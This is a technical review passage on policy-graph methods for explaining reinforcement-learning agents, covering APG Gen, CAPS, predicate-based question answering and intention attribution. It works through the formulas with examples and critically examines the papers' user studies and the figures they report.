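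The average value is −2 whether switch 1 is off or on, and the same is true of switch 2. Both importances are therefore zero, so APG Gen keeps the four states together however small ε is. The graph shows the door opening half the time, although the switches determine when it opens. Flipping either switch changes the value by 2 in every state, but the paper's interpretation of ε implies that flipping one should have no effect.

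The same problem is well known in research on decision trees, which also sort examples by testing one feature at a time. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, explain that a tree with four leaves can compute whether two features differ, but the usual methods for growing trees can't reliably find it because neither feature alone is correlated with the answer. Before these methods do better than guessing, they may split on so many irrelevant features that the number of leaves is exponential in the number of features. In the same situation, APG Gen stops splitting and leaves a node that looks finished.

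Blanc and colleagues propose scoring each feature by its correlations both alone and in small combinations with others. With features coded as −1 and +1, the score of feature i is

Σ (1 − δ)^|S| · E[f(x) · Π x_j]²,

where f is the quantity to predict, E is the average over the examples, the sum runs over small sets S of features that include i, the product runs over the features j in S, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of larger sets. For the two switches, the single-feature terms are zero. For the pair, the average of the value times the product is (−1 + 3 + 3 − 1)/4 = 1, so with δ = 0.1 each switch scores 0.9² = 0.81. After a split on either switch, the other has an importance of 1 in both halves by the ordinary formula. The drawback is that the cost rises steeply with the size of the sets. The guarantee that Blanc and colleagues prove also covers only yes-or-no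 answers and uniformly random examples, so APG Gen could borrow the score but not the guarantee.

Another solution is to look ahead. LicketySPLIT, a method described in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), judges each possible first split by how well ordinary one-feature splitting would do afterwards. In an example constructed to show the difference, ordinary splitting does barely better than chance, while LicketySPLIT is almost always right.

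The simplest remedy is to add "the switches differ" as a feature, since Zien and colleagues allow any function of the input, including combinations of features, but someone has to know to add it. Adding every pair would increase the number of features from 15 to 120 and multiply the worst-case running time by 64, and the method would still miss a value that depended on three switches in the same way.

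Perfect cancellation may be uncommon in practice. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) acknowledges this objection and proves that methods that split on one feature at a time can build needlessly large trees even for monotone functions, in which turning a feature on never lowers the result. PrereqWorld is monotone, since an agent with an extra item can follow its old plan and skip making whatever it already has. An item therefore can't help in one state and hurt in another, as a switch does here, so tests in PrereqWorld can't show how often such effects cancel elsewhere.

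### When equal values hide different behaviour

Topin and Veloso call states interchangeable if, starting from any of them, the agent has about the same chance of taking each action at every future time step. Checking this directly would require knowing the transitions for all states and averaging over all possible futures, so they use the value function instead. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. They say APG Gen would also work with other measures.

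This reasoning fails when different courses of action lead to equal rewards. Suppose an agent picks up parcels and carries each one to a north or south depot, depending on its label. Both depots are ten steps away and give the same reward. Every pick-up state has the same action and the same value, so the label has an importance of zero. The graph will show the agent going north or south at random after picking up a parcel, even though the label determines the direction.

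The opposite error makes the graph larger than necessary. If fragile parcels earn the agent double the reward but it handles them exactly like other parcels, their states have higher values, and APG Gen may give them separate nodes. A better measure for both kinds of parcel would be the probability that the agent goes north on its next move.

In PrereqWorld, every move but the last carries the same penalty, so an agent's value depends only on the number of moves it expects to make before finishing. States with the same action but different futures often differ in that number, so value is a better substitute here than it would be in the parcel task.

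### Explaining a single state

APG Gen can record which features it split on to create each node. Among the recorded states, a state belongs to a node if and only if the policy takes the node's action there and the state has the node's value for each of those features. Topin and Veloso explain a state by listing those features as the relevant ones. In the four-item graph with ε = 0.9, the explanation for an agent with no items is that it makes item 4, and the relevant fact is that it has no item 3.

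A change in a feature missing from such a list can still affect what the agent does, contrary to one of the two conclusions they draw from the list. In the four-item example, every state in the "make 4" group lacks item 4. That feature is constant within the group, so APG Gen never splits on it and it isn't on the list. But if the agent did have item 4, it would make item 3 instead. Sorting by action in step 2 already used this information without recording it.

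Listing every feature that is constant within a node would fix this case. Topin and Veloso seem to do something similar in an example with eight items. They describe one node as the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, the two prerequisites for its next action, making item 1. The group could not have been split on those items, because the agent has both in every state where it makes item 1.

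Constant features don't solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent opens a door if it has either of two keys. The "open" group includes states with the first key, the second key or both, so neither key is constant. If all these states have the same value, APG Gen doesn't split the group. The explanation then includes neither key, even though an agent with only one key would act differently without it.

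Their other conclusion, that changing a relevant feature would make the agent treat the state differently, may not hold. Suppose a state's value is −1 if the agent has both a map and a lamp, and −3 otherwise. The map and the lamp each have an importance of 0.5. With ε = 0.4, APG Gen might split on the map first, then split the states with a map by whether the agent also has a lamp. States with only a map are then in a different node from states with neither item, although both have a value of −3 and the agent may go on to do the same things from either. Unlike partition refinement, APG Gen separates all states that differ in the feature it splits on, even if the agent behaves the same way in them, and it never rejoins them.

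We can still match a state outside the record to a node using the policy's action and the relevant features, but it is then a prediction that the agent will go on to behave as it does from the other states in that node. Suppose the four-item record included only two "make 4" states, both without item 3. Item 3 would be constant, so the node would have no condition on item 3, and its only edge would lead to "make 3". An agent that has item 3 and needs item 4 would match this node, but would go on to make item 1. Gaps in the record can also affect the edges. The printed algorithm finds where a transition leads by looking up the next state in a table of recorded starting states, and a state missing from that table has to be placed by the same kind of prediction.

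### How well it worked in PrereqWorld

Topin and Veloso generated 100 random instances for each setting they tested. The first two experiments used 15 items, giving 32,768 states. The agent already has the target item in half of these, so it still has to act in the other 16,384.

The first experiment tested how well the graphs predict feature importance beyond the recorded states. The researchers built graphs from part of the 16,384 states, then checked in 1,000 states per instance whether the graph correctly classified each feature as important or unimportant. Graphs built from 10 per cent of the states were correct more than 93 per cent of the time, rising to 98.7 per cent with 80 per cent of the states, in both deterministic and stochastic instances. The researchers believe the remaining errors come from the order in which APG Gen makes its splits.

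This is good evidence that the method finds real regularities in this environment. But each state has 15 features, so 93 per cent accuracy means about one wrong classification per state on average, and 98.7 per cent means about one every five states. The researchers also give no baseline. If only three of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would be 80 per cent accurate.

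The second experiment used graphs built from half the states to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. Predictions were consistently correct in deterministic instances. In two stochastic versions, accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as one would expect if each step through the graph adds a small error. The paper attributes the decline to averaging transition probabilities over the recorded states in each node.

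The third experiment measured the size of the graph as the number of items grew from 5 to 30. Each new item doubled the number of states, which rose from 32 to 1,073,741,824. Topin and Veloso report that the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the growth in nodes as linear, which is still much slower than the growth in states.

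They suggest that the size depends more on how many actions a task takes than on how many states it has. But their instances can't be used to separate the effect of the number of actions from that of the number of items, because they kept only instances in which the agent needed about 2m actions on average for m items, to within 10 per cent. This selection also sets a lower limit on the size of an exact graph. In a deterministic instance, a run can't visit the same node of such a graph twice, or the agent would loop forever. The graph therefore needs at least as many nodes as the longest run has moves. With 30 items, that is at least 54 nodes, which is a lot for a person to read.

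A small graph can also require a very large record of transitions. In this experiment, the researchers used transitions from half the states in which the agent still had to act, or about 268 million transitions with 30 items. The running time is linear in the number of transitions, but a record that covers a fixed share of the states grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Beyond the artificial task

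In these experiments, Topin and Veloso calculated the agents' policies and values by value iteration instead of having the agents learn by trial and error. Value iteration applies the equations for the optimal value repeatedly until the values stop changing. A neural network's value estimates, by contrast, contain errors, and an error that happens to vary with a feature can cause a split or hide one.

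PrereqWorld also made it easy to choose ε. In most larger environments, the agent will sometimes have two almost equally good actions, so the smallest gap in value between its best and second-best actions is close to zero. APG Gen would then keep splitting on tiny differences in value.

The features were also ideal, since each state was just a list of yes-or-no facts. In a driving or video game environment, someone has to define suitable features first. If the agent reacts to something that none of them captures, splitting will not reveal it.

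Other researchers later tested APG Gen in different environments. In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own method and that of Zahavy and colleagues in five standard test environments, including Blackjack and Mountain Car, using agents trained to follow stochastic policies. They measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps and averaged the results for ten graphs from each method. Their method matched or beat the others everywhere except in one grid environment, where APG Gen did better. This environment is Gridworld in *CAPS* but Cliffworld in the journal version, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023). According to both papers, APG Gen did better there because it "attempts to memorize" pairs of states and actions, which works when the policy is nearly deterministic.

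Sorting by action already gives perfect fidelity on the recorded states of a deterministic agent, so the weaker results elsewhere probably reflect the agents' random choices and states missing from the record. This comparison partly tests APG Gen outside its intended use, because Topin and Veloso designed it for deterministic policies only. McCalmon and colleagues add that APG Gen's graphs can quickly become too large for stochastic policies and bigger environments. The graphs they showed to people also had no labels on the nodes, and hardly anyone could match a scene from Mountain Car to the right node.

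## How are nodes labelled in words and shown at several levels of detail?

McCalmon and colleagues designed CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) for people who know little about reinforcement learning. The method describes each node in ordinary phrases, such as "high up on the left slope", and lets the reader switch between coarser and finer graphs of the same agent.

CAPS needs fewer than 500 recorded moves, which may come from several runs. Each record contains the state, the action, the next state, the agent's estimate of the state's value, and the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the actions. With three actions, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. The user supplies a list of predicates, which CAPS uses only after it has formed the groups.

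### Separating real states from artificial ones

CAPS groups the records with CLTree, a clustering algorithm that Bing Liu, Yiyuan Xia and Philip Yu published in 2004. CLTree adds artificial points, spread evenly over the space, and grows a decision tree to separate the real points from the artificial ones, testing one feature at a time. According to *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011), CLTree adds as many artificial points as real ones, and the tree divides the space into dense and sparse regions.

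Suppose an agent's recorded positions lie on a line from 0 to 10, with ten between 0 and 2 and ten between 8 and 10. CLTree adds 20 artificial points, about two per unit of length. A cut at 2 leaves ten real points and four artificial ones on the left. A second cut at 8 separates the middle, with twelve artificial points and no real ones, from the right-hand end, with ten real and four artificial. The two ends become clusters. *FIND IT*, a paper on another clustering algorithm, explains that on real data the tree usually makes too many regions at first, so CLTree prunes and merges them.

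These cuts fall where the agent rarely goes, which may not be where its behaviour changes. McCalmon and colleagues note that states with similar features don't always share an action or a value, so their method clusters on all three.

In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) object to using either the action or the value to help define nodes. If the action helped to define a node, citing the node to explain the action is circular. If the value did, two nodes may have similar descriptions but different values, which is hard to explain to someone who has no intuition for what a value means. The first objection matters less for a reader who only wants to know what the agent does, but the second applies to any reader, because a person watching the agent can't see the value that separates the two nodes.

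### Moving up and down the tree

A tree cut off at height 4 has at most 16 leaves, and one cut off at height 5 has at most 32. Going down a level splits some nodes and leaves the others unchanged, so every node in the finer graph lies inside one node of the coarser graph. Separate runs of k-means with different numbers of clusters don't guarantee this nesting.

The nesting lets a reader investigate a node with mixed actions. Suppose the agent goes right on 28 of the 40 recorded moves from a node, or 70 per cent. One level down, the node might split into two parts, one where the agent goes right on 27 of 30 moves and another where it goes right on only 1 of 10. The agent's behaviour is then much more predictable than it appeared in the coarse graph. If both parts still show 70 per cent, the agent may be choosing at random, although a deeper split could still reveal a pattern.

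CAPS puts actions and their probabilities on the edges, because an agent with a stochastic policy may take several actions in one node.

For readers who don't want to choose a height themselves, CAPS picks the one that minimises

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes,

where α sets the penalty for size. The action entropy here is that of the mix of actions within a node. It is 0 if the agent took the same action in all the node's states. The value error compares each node's average value, V(c), with an estimate from the nodes it leads to:

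(1/N) Σ (V(c) − V_est(c))², with V_est(c) = γ Σ P(c, c′) V(c′),

where N is the number of nodes.

Both the conference paper and the 2023 journal version by Liu and colleagues print the estimate without the immediate reward. Even a perfect graph therefore has a value error above zero whenever its nodes have rewards. Worse, the missing reward can reverse the ranking of the graphs.

Take an agent that walks four steps to a goal, with a reward of −1 for each step and no discounting. The four states have values of −4, −3, −2 and −1. We can put them all in one node, pair them off in order, or keep them separate:

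| Nodes | Value error as printed | Value error with the reward included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

With one node, for example, the average value is −2.5 and three moves in four stay in the node, so the printed estimate is ¾ × (−2.5) = −1.875. The two values differ by 0.625, which is 0.39 when squared. The agent always takes the same action, so the entropy term is zero for every graph, and optimizing the printed objective yields the single node no matter how small the size penalty is. If the reward were included and the penalty were small enough, optimizing the objective would yield the exact graph.

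Liu and colleagues plot the value error against the size of the graph and find that it falls as the graph grows, the opposite of the trend in the middle column. This may be because their program includes the reward, or because other errors mattered more in the environment they plotted. Either way, the formula affects only the choice of height, not the groups available at each height or the probabilities on their edges.

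The objective also adds quantities in different units. Doubling every reward quadruples the value error but doesn't change the entropy, so two agents that act identically could get graphs of different sizes because their rewards are scaled differently.

### Turning predicates into a label

CAPS applies the predicates only after clustering, so changing the vocabulary changes the labels and nothing else. The groups, the edges and the fidelity stay the same. Policy graphs that start from predicates work the other way round, and their nodes match the chosen phrases exactly. In CAPS, a cluster may straddle several phrases, and the labelling procedure has to summarise the mixture:

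1. Check every predicate in every state of the node.
2. Keep the predicates that are true in more than a share β of the states.
3. Join two of these with "or" if they can't both be true in the same state. The user has to sort the predicates into such mutually exclusive sets beforehand.
4. Join any other pair with "and" if their correlation across the node's states is above a threshold δ, and with "or" if it isn't.

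The threshold β replaces a stricter rule from a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah, which used only predicates that were true in every state of a node, so a single exception could remove a phrase. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the older method produced no description for one node. For another, it gave only "Cart is moving left", while CAPS added that the cart was in the middle and that the pole was either upright or stabilising to the left. The CAPS label is more informative but, unlike the older one, may be false for some states in the node.

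#### One cluster by hand

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The state consists of its position and velocity, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. McCalmon and colleagues used five predicates for position and five for velocity. Suppose a node contains these ten states, and the agent's policy is deterministic:

| States | Position | Velocity | Action |
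|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | On the left slope | Moving left quickly | Accelerate left |
| 4 | At the bottom | Moving right slowly | Accelerate right |
| 1 | High up on the left slope | Not moving | Accelerate right |

With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the phrases for the last state drop out because each is true in only a tenth of the node. That leaves four phrases, two for position and two for velocity. The phrases in each pair exclude each other, so they are joined by "or".

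The correlations show which positions occur with which velocities. "On the left slope" and "moving left quickly" are true in exactly the same states, so their correlation is 1. "At the bottom" and "moving right slowly" also have a correlation of 1, for the same reason. "On the left slope" and "moving right slowly" are never true together. Their shares are 0.5 and 0.4, so their covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.49, gives a correlation of about −0.82.

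This is enough information to label the node accurately as "on the left slope and moving left quickly, or at the bottom and moving right slowly". But the printed algorithm adds the pairs one at a time and has no rule for brackets. The published labels group the alternatives for each attribute and then join the attributes with "and", which makes our node's label "on the left slope or at the bottom, and moving left quickly or moving right slowly".

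That label fits four combinations of position and velocity, two of which never occurred. McCalmon and colleagues say that their labels present combinations that did occur, but a reader can't tell from this one which those are. The edges show the agent accelerating left half the time and right half the time, so a reader would conclude that it acts inconsistently somewhere on the left of the valley. In fact it takes one action on the slope and another at the bottom. Listing the most common full combinations with their shares, here 50 and 40 per cent, would avoid the problem. Moving one level down the tree might also separate the two situations.

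Correlation is also the wrong test for phrases that are nearly always true. Suppose two phrases are each true in 90 per cent of the states, independently. Both are then true in 81 per cent of the states, but their correlation is zero, so the rule joins them with "or". A phrase that is true in every state has no variation, so its correlation with any other phrase is undefined. The published Mountain Car graph has a node labelled "At the bottom and Moving right slowly", so the program probably treats at least some of these cases differently from the printed rule.

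#### Labels without predicates

Users have to add a new class of predicates whenever they apply CAPS to another task, according to the instructions for the code that McCalmon and colleagues released. Bekkemoen and Langseth argue that this doesn't scale to complex environments. Their method, ASAP, labels each node with the features that matter to the policy there.

ASAP gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and replaces the feature with a mixture of its real value and its value at the start of the game, in proportion to the weight. It is trained to keep the weights small, leave the policy's action probabilities almost unchanged, and group states with similar weights. In the Mountain Car graph, one node contains states in which the agent accelerates left because of the car's velocity and ignores its position. ASAP needs no hand-written phrases, but it identifies which features matter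 without giving their values, so Bekkemoen and Langseth show typical states beside the graph. The features must also be meaningful, which rules out raw pixels.

### Marking the critical nodes

CAPS outlines some nodes in red as "critical", meaning that taking a particular action there is important. It averages the entropy of the agent's action probabilities over the states in each node, and marks the tenth of nodes with the lowest averages. An agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11, far below the maximum of 1.10. For agents that give no action probabilities, CAPS uses the gap between the best and worst action values, the same measure of importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips.

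The two measures can disagree. Low entropy shows that the agent strongly favours one action, which it may do even where any action would work. A gap in action values is closer to what people mean by "critical", though it relies on the agent's own estimates. The cut-off is also relative, so CAPS will mark a node as critical even in a task where no single action matters much.

Policy entropy is also easy to confuse with the objective's entropy term, which measures the mix of actions across a node. In our hand-worked cluster, the agent is certain of its action in every state, so its policy entropy would be zero. CAPS could therefore mark the node as critical while also showing that the agent accelerates left and right equally often.

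Two nodes in the Blackjack graph are critical. In both, the player has a good hand, the dealer doesn't, and the agent stops drawing cards. In another node, the player's hand is worth 16 or less and the agent always draws. Several edges lead out of this node because the next card is random.

### The Mountain Car graph

The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill to the flag from a standstill, so the agent first has to rock the car back and forth to build up speed. A person who sees the valley for the first time might instead expect the agent to accelerate right the whole way.

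The CAPS graph starts with the car at the bottom of the valley, where the agent switches between accelerating left, accelerating right and not accelerating. Eventually the car gets high up the left slope. The node for this position is critical, and the agent stops accelerating there with high probability. The car then rolls down through the valley, rises rapidly up the right slope and reaches the goal. A newcomer can learn the main idea of this strategy from the graph, but would not guess it from a picture of the valley or the goal of the task.

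McCalmon and colleagues attribute the mixture of actions at the bottom to a stochastic policy. It could also come from merging states with different velocities, as in our example, and we can't tell which from the graph alone. The probabilities are estimated from small samples too. If a node accounts for 40 recorded moves, an action that the agent takes there once in 40 moves on average has a 36 per cent chance of never appearing in the record. An edge marked "100%" therefore doesn't rule out occasional exceptions.

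### Fidelity in five environments

The conference paper lists the five test environments as Blackjack, Cliffworld, Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. The journal version replaces Cartpole and Lunar Lander with Gridworld and Taxi. CAPS fell behind in only one environment, where APG Gen did better. The conference paper calls this grid environment Gridworld, which isn't on its own list, but the journal version calls it Cliffworld, which is on both lists. Both papers show the results only as bar charts. CAPS had similar fidelity for agents trained with PPO, which learns a stochastic policy, and for agents trained as DQNs.

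A graph of a stochastic agent can't reach full fidelity. If the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even a perfect description predicts its next action correctly only half the time. CAPS has an advantage on this measure because it clusters partly on the action and chooses the tree height partly by how uniform the actions are in each node. Its good fidelity shows that the design works as intended, but the labels don't affect the score.

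### Could people use the graphs?

To test the labels, McCalmon and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a single frame from Mountain Car. Each worker also saw a graph from one of the three methods, except for a control group that got no graph. The workers had to pick the node that matched the frame and then, after learning the correct answer, say which action the agent would probably take next. The frames came from three points in one run, with the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope.

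| Graph shown | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct | Both correct, 20 longest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | – |
| APG Gen | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
| SAMDP | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 10% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 80% |

The abstract reports that people with a CAPS graph were right 80 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the next best method. Those figures come from only the 20 slowest responses per method. Over all responses, they are 70 per cent and 16 per cent. The difference is far too large to put down to chance either way, but selecting the slowest responses makes a fourfold advantage look eightfold. The conference paper reports 120 workers, but the responses add up to 163, the number given in the journal version.

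The workers without a graph did much worse than chance. Only one answer in 33 was correct, while guessing among the three possible actions would be right about a third of the time. The researchers had chosen Mountain Car because the agent's actions can be counter-intuitive, and the workers' intuitions about these frames were evidently wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that a graph can correct a mistaken expectation, but the improvement might be smaller in a task where people already guess well.

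Neither rival graph had verbal labels, although the SAMDP graph had pictures. A worker who sees a car on a slope can look for the word "slope" in a CAPS graph, but has few clues in a graph of unlabelled circles. The first question therefore tests the labels at least as much as the clustering. To separate the two effects, McCalmon and colleagues could have applied their labelling procedure, which works on any groups of states, to the rival graphs, or shown some workers the CAPS graph without its labels.

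Labels may not account for the whole difference. By the second question, every worker knew the correct node and only had to read off the action, yet 28 per cent did so correctly with APG Gen's graph and 47 per cent with the SAMDP. The size of the graphs, their layout and a mixture of actions in one node could each have made this harder, and the study didn't vary them separately.

### Teams of agents

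Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, adapted CAPS to teams in which each agent follows its own policy. They drew one graph per agent from 100 runs and set the graphs side by side. For nine agents with seven search-and-rescue tasks, the graphs had 534 nodes in total. Their alternative, a Hasse diagram that shows which tasks must come before others and which agents do them, had only eight. In a 20-person study, participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the Hasse diagrams and 3.1 with the adapted CAPS graphs.

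The size comparison is uneven, because a Hasse diagram covers a single run and the graphs cover all 100. The adaptation also seems to have lost the merging of similar states and the penalty on extra nodes that keep CAPS graphs small. In all four environments, the number of nodes exceeds the number of edges by exactly the number of agents, as it would if each agent's graph were a tree of task sequences whose branches never rejoin. Such a tree grows with every new sequence. The user study still shows a difficulty with drawing one graph per agent, because readers have to work out for themselves how the agents cooperate.

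### Adding "what if" questions

The 2023 version by Liu and colleagues keeps the clustering and labels, and adds to each node the number of steps the agent needs to finish the task from there and the probability that it fails. In Mountain Car, the node "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly" shows 47 steps and a failure probability of zero. Both numbers are averages, so a node that merged one state 20 steps from the goal with another 74 steps away would also show 47.

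To answer "Why didn't the agent do something else?", Liu and colleagues force the agent to take a different action in a critical node, then let it follow its own policy again. If the forced action leads to a longer run or a higher risk of failure, that is the explanation. The same experiment could check whether the nodes outlined in red are critical, since a node where no forced action changes the outcome isn't critical in the ordinary sense. Because the agent returns to its usual policy immediately, the result shows how well it recovers from a single mistake. Following another strategy throughout may lead to a different result.

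Estimating the risk of failure takes much more data than drawing the graph. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict this risk from about 100,000 samples, at least 200 times as many as CAPS needs for its nodes and edges.

They tested the addition on university students, who rated their confidence from 0 to 3, answered three questions about a graph, asked up to three "what if" questions, and then rated their confidence again:

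| Environment | People | Confidence rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 44 | 21 (48%) | 15 (34%) | 8 (18%) |
| Gridworld | 51 | 15 (29%) | 26 (51%) | 10 (20%) |

The abstract reports that confidence rose for 68.2 per cent of people, which matches neither row of the table. In Mountain Car, that would be 30 of the 44 people, but the table gives 21. In Gridworld, 22 of the 26 people whose confidence stayed the same had started at the maximum, so theirs couldn't rise.

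These changes can't be credited to the counterfactuals alone. The first rating, which the students gave before seeing the graph, concerned their understanding of the environment, while the last concerned the agent's behaviour. No comparison group used the graph without asking "what if" questions. The students did well on the three questions about the graph, with 98 per cent correct on two of them in Mountain Car, but they answered these before asking any "what if" questions.

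Higher confidence isn't always an improvement. In Gridworld, 80 per cent of the students whose confidence rose had correctly estimated how many steps the agent would take, compared with only 40 per cent of those whose confidence fell. Some of those students may have lost confidence because they noticed that they had misunderstood the agent.

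## Can a policy graph answer questions about what an agent does and why?

CAPS uses predicates only to label groups of states after forming them. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) instead uses them to define the nodes, so all states with the same predicate values share a node. Hayes and Shah wanted people who work alongside a robot to be able to ask about its behaviour in ordinary language, because they may learn little from reading its control code. They applied the method to both hand-written and trained controllers.

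### Three questions and a Boolean expression

A person can ask when the robot takes a certain action, what it does in a certain situation, or why it didn't take a certain action. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, give a procedure for each question, adapted from Hayes and Shah. Suppose a delivery robot has three predicates and a record of 100 moves:

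| Holding a part | South of the delivery area | Battery low | Moves | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 30 | go north 30 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | go north 6, charge 4 |
| yes | no | no | 20 | put the part down 20 |
| no | yes | no | 30 | fetch a part 30 |
| no | yes | yes | 10 | charge 10 |

To answer "When do you go north?", the procedure collects the nodes where going north is the most common action, which are the top two rows. Their full description is "holding and south and not low, or holding and south and low". The battery makes no difference, so this shortens to "holding and south". Hayes and Shah do the shortening with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which repeatedly merges terms that differ in a single predicate. A template then turns the result into a sentence: "I go north when I am holding a part and south of the delivery area." This answer omits the four times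 the robot went to charge instead, because going north was still the most common action in that node.

The question "What do you do when the battery is low?" matches two nodes. Across both, the agent charges in 14 of 20 moves and goes north in the other 6, so the answer is that it charges 70 per cent of the time and goes north 30 per cent of the time.

Suppose the robot is empty-handed, south of the delivery area and low on battery, and someone asks why it didn't go north. The procedure looks for similar nodes where going north is the most common action, measuring similarity by how many predicates differ. The second row differs only in that the robot is holding a part, so the answer is that the robot didn't go north because it wasn't holding one. But this answer only compares two recorded situations, and nobody tested what the robot would do if it were handed a part.

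Three of the eight combinations never occur in the record, and in all three the robot is not south of the delivery area. Boolean minimisation can treat these missing combinations as "don't care" cases, which allows shorter answers. The answer to "When do you put the part down?" then becomes "when I am not south of the delivery area". This is correct for every recorded move, but it also applies to a robot that is holding nothing.

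### Two cooks in one kitchen

Domènech i Vila and colleagues tested predicate graphs in Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks must put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and take it to a serving hatch. Both cooks receive every reward, whichever one earned it. In some of the five kitchens, each cook can work alone. In one, called Random 0, a counter divides the room, and one cook must pass onions and dishes across it to the other.

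The researchers described each state with ten predicates, most of which have more than two possible values. Two give what the agent and its partner are holding, and one gives the state of the pot. Six give the next move on the quickest route to an onion, a tomato, a dish, the pot, the hatch and a finished soup. The last gives the partner's compass direction. Together they allow 37,324,800 combinations. The researchers recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 moves, or 600,000 moves at most, so the graph includes less than 2 per cent of the combinations. When a combination was missing, they used a node that differed from it in one predicate, if there was one.

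The six route predicates make the graph much easier to read. "The agent goes left when the quickest way to the pot is left" suggests it is heading for the pot. But the predicates already encode the quickest route, so the graph can't show how the agent finds its way.

Some answers were easy to interpret. The agent uses the "interact" action, for example, when it is empty-handed, the pot is cooking and a pile of dishes is in front of it. It picks up a dish, which it will need for the soup. A "why not" question was less successful. To explain why an agent with a dish didn't go up, the procedure returned a similar situation in which it did, where the nearest soup was above it. The researchers admit that this doesn't make clear why the agent went left instead, and that going left may have been a poor choice.

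The researchers tested the graphs by using them to play the game. One version of this surrogate agent always took the most common action in the current node, while another chose actions according to their recorded probabilities. The first scored higher than the original agents in two kitchens but failed in a third, where the second did almost as well as the original. A surrogate that outscores the original must be acting differently, so its higher score doesn't make it a better explanation. The researchers recommend using the probabilities.

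An earlier Cartpole experiment shows that two agents can also behave differently when their scores are nearly equal. The original agent succeeded in 78.65 per cent of games and its surrogate in 78.16 per cent, but the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26.

Predicates about the partner mattered most in the divided kitchen. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player averaged 108 points there with its partner. Its surrogate lost all 108 without the partner's location, even when its predicates included what the partner was holding. With the location, it matched the original. But for another agent in the same kitchen, trained together with its partner, the surrogate lost at most 20 of 395 points with any of the four predicate sets. The information a graph needs therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

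*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also answers questions about teams of agents, and summarizes how the agents cooperate and in what order they do their tasks.

### From actions to goals

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to a predicate graph so that it can be used to explain an agent's actions by what the agent is trying to achieve. In their example, a cook who is asked why she is putting a pot of water on the stove will probably say that she is making pasta. The explanation from a predicate graph without goals would be that the pot was full and the stove was free.

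A person begins by proposing a "desire", a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩ made up of a region of nodes and an action. For serving soup, the region S_d contains every node in which the agent is holding soup and facing the hatch, and a_d is "interact". To help test the proposal, the graph gives how often the agent is in the region and how often it takes the action there. In one kitchen, the agent trained with the imitation human never entered the region of any proposed desire, but the pair still scored 102 points because its partner did all the work.

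An agent is rarely in a position to fulfil a desire immediately. The researchers therefore calculate the probability that it will do so later, which they call its intention:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last node of p),

where the sum runs over every path p from node s to the region that doesn't fulfil the desire on the way, and P(p) is the product of the probabilities along the path.

The algorithm works backwards from the region, where each node starts with the probability that the agent takes the action there. It multiplies this value by the probability of each move into the node, adds the result to the node the move came from, and repeats the process from there. It ignores moves that fulfil the desire, since following them would also count later fulfilments and could push the total above 1. It also drops any value below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

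Suppose a graph has three nodes. In "Away" the agent holds soup in the kitchen away from the hatch, in "Hatch" it holds soup in front of the hatch, and in "Empty" it holds nothing.

| From | Action | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | walk | Hatch | 0.8 |
| Away | put the soup down | Empty | 0.2 |
| Hatch | interact | Empty | 0.9 |
| Hatch | step back | Away | 0.1 |
| Empty | wait | Empty | 1 |

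Hatch starts with 0.9, and Away receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because the agent sometimes steps back from Hatch to Away, Hatch receives another 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072. This adds 0.8 × 0.072 ≈ 0.058 to Away, and so on. The totals settle at 0.978 for Hatch and 0.783 for Away, while Empty stays at 0.

The agent has an attributed intention in every node where I_d(s) is at least C, the "commitment threshold". With C = 0.5, it has an attributed intention to serve soup in both Hatch and Away, but with C = 0.8, it has one only in Hatch.

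The same numbers can be used to answer three kinds of question. The answer to "What do you intend to do?" is every desire above the threshold. The answer to "How?" is a path found by moving repeatedly to the neighbour with the highest probability. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent holding a dish at a finished pot would take the soup, go right, go down and serve it. The answer to "Why did you do that?" is the expected change in probability. In the three-node graph, walking from Away to Hatch raises the probability from 0.783 to 0.978, so it furthers the intention to serve soup. Putting the soup down reduces the probability to 0, so the desire to serve soup can't explain that action.

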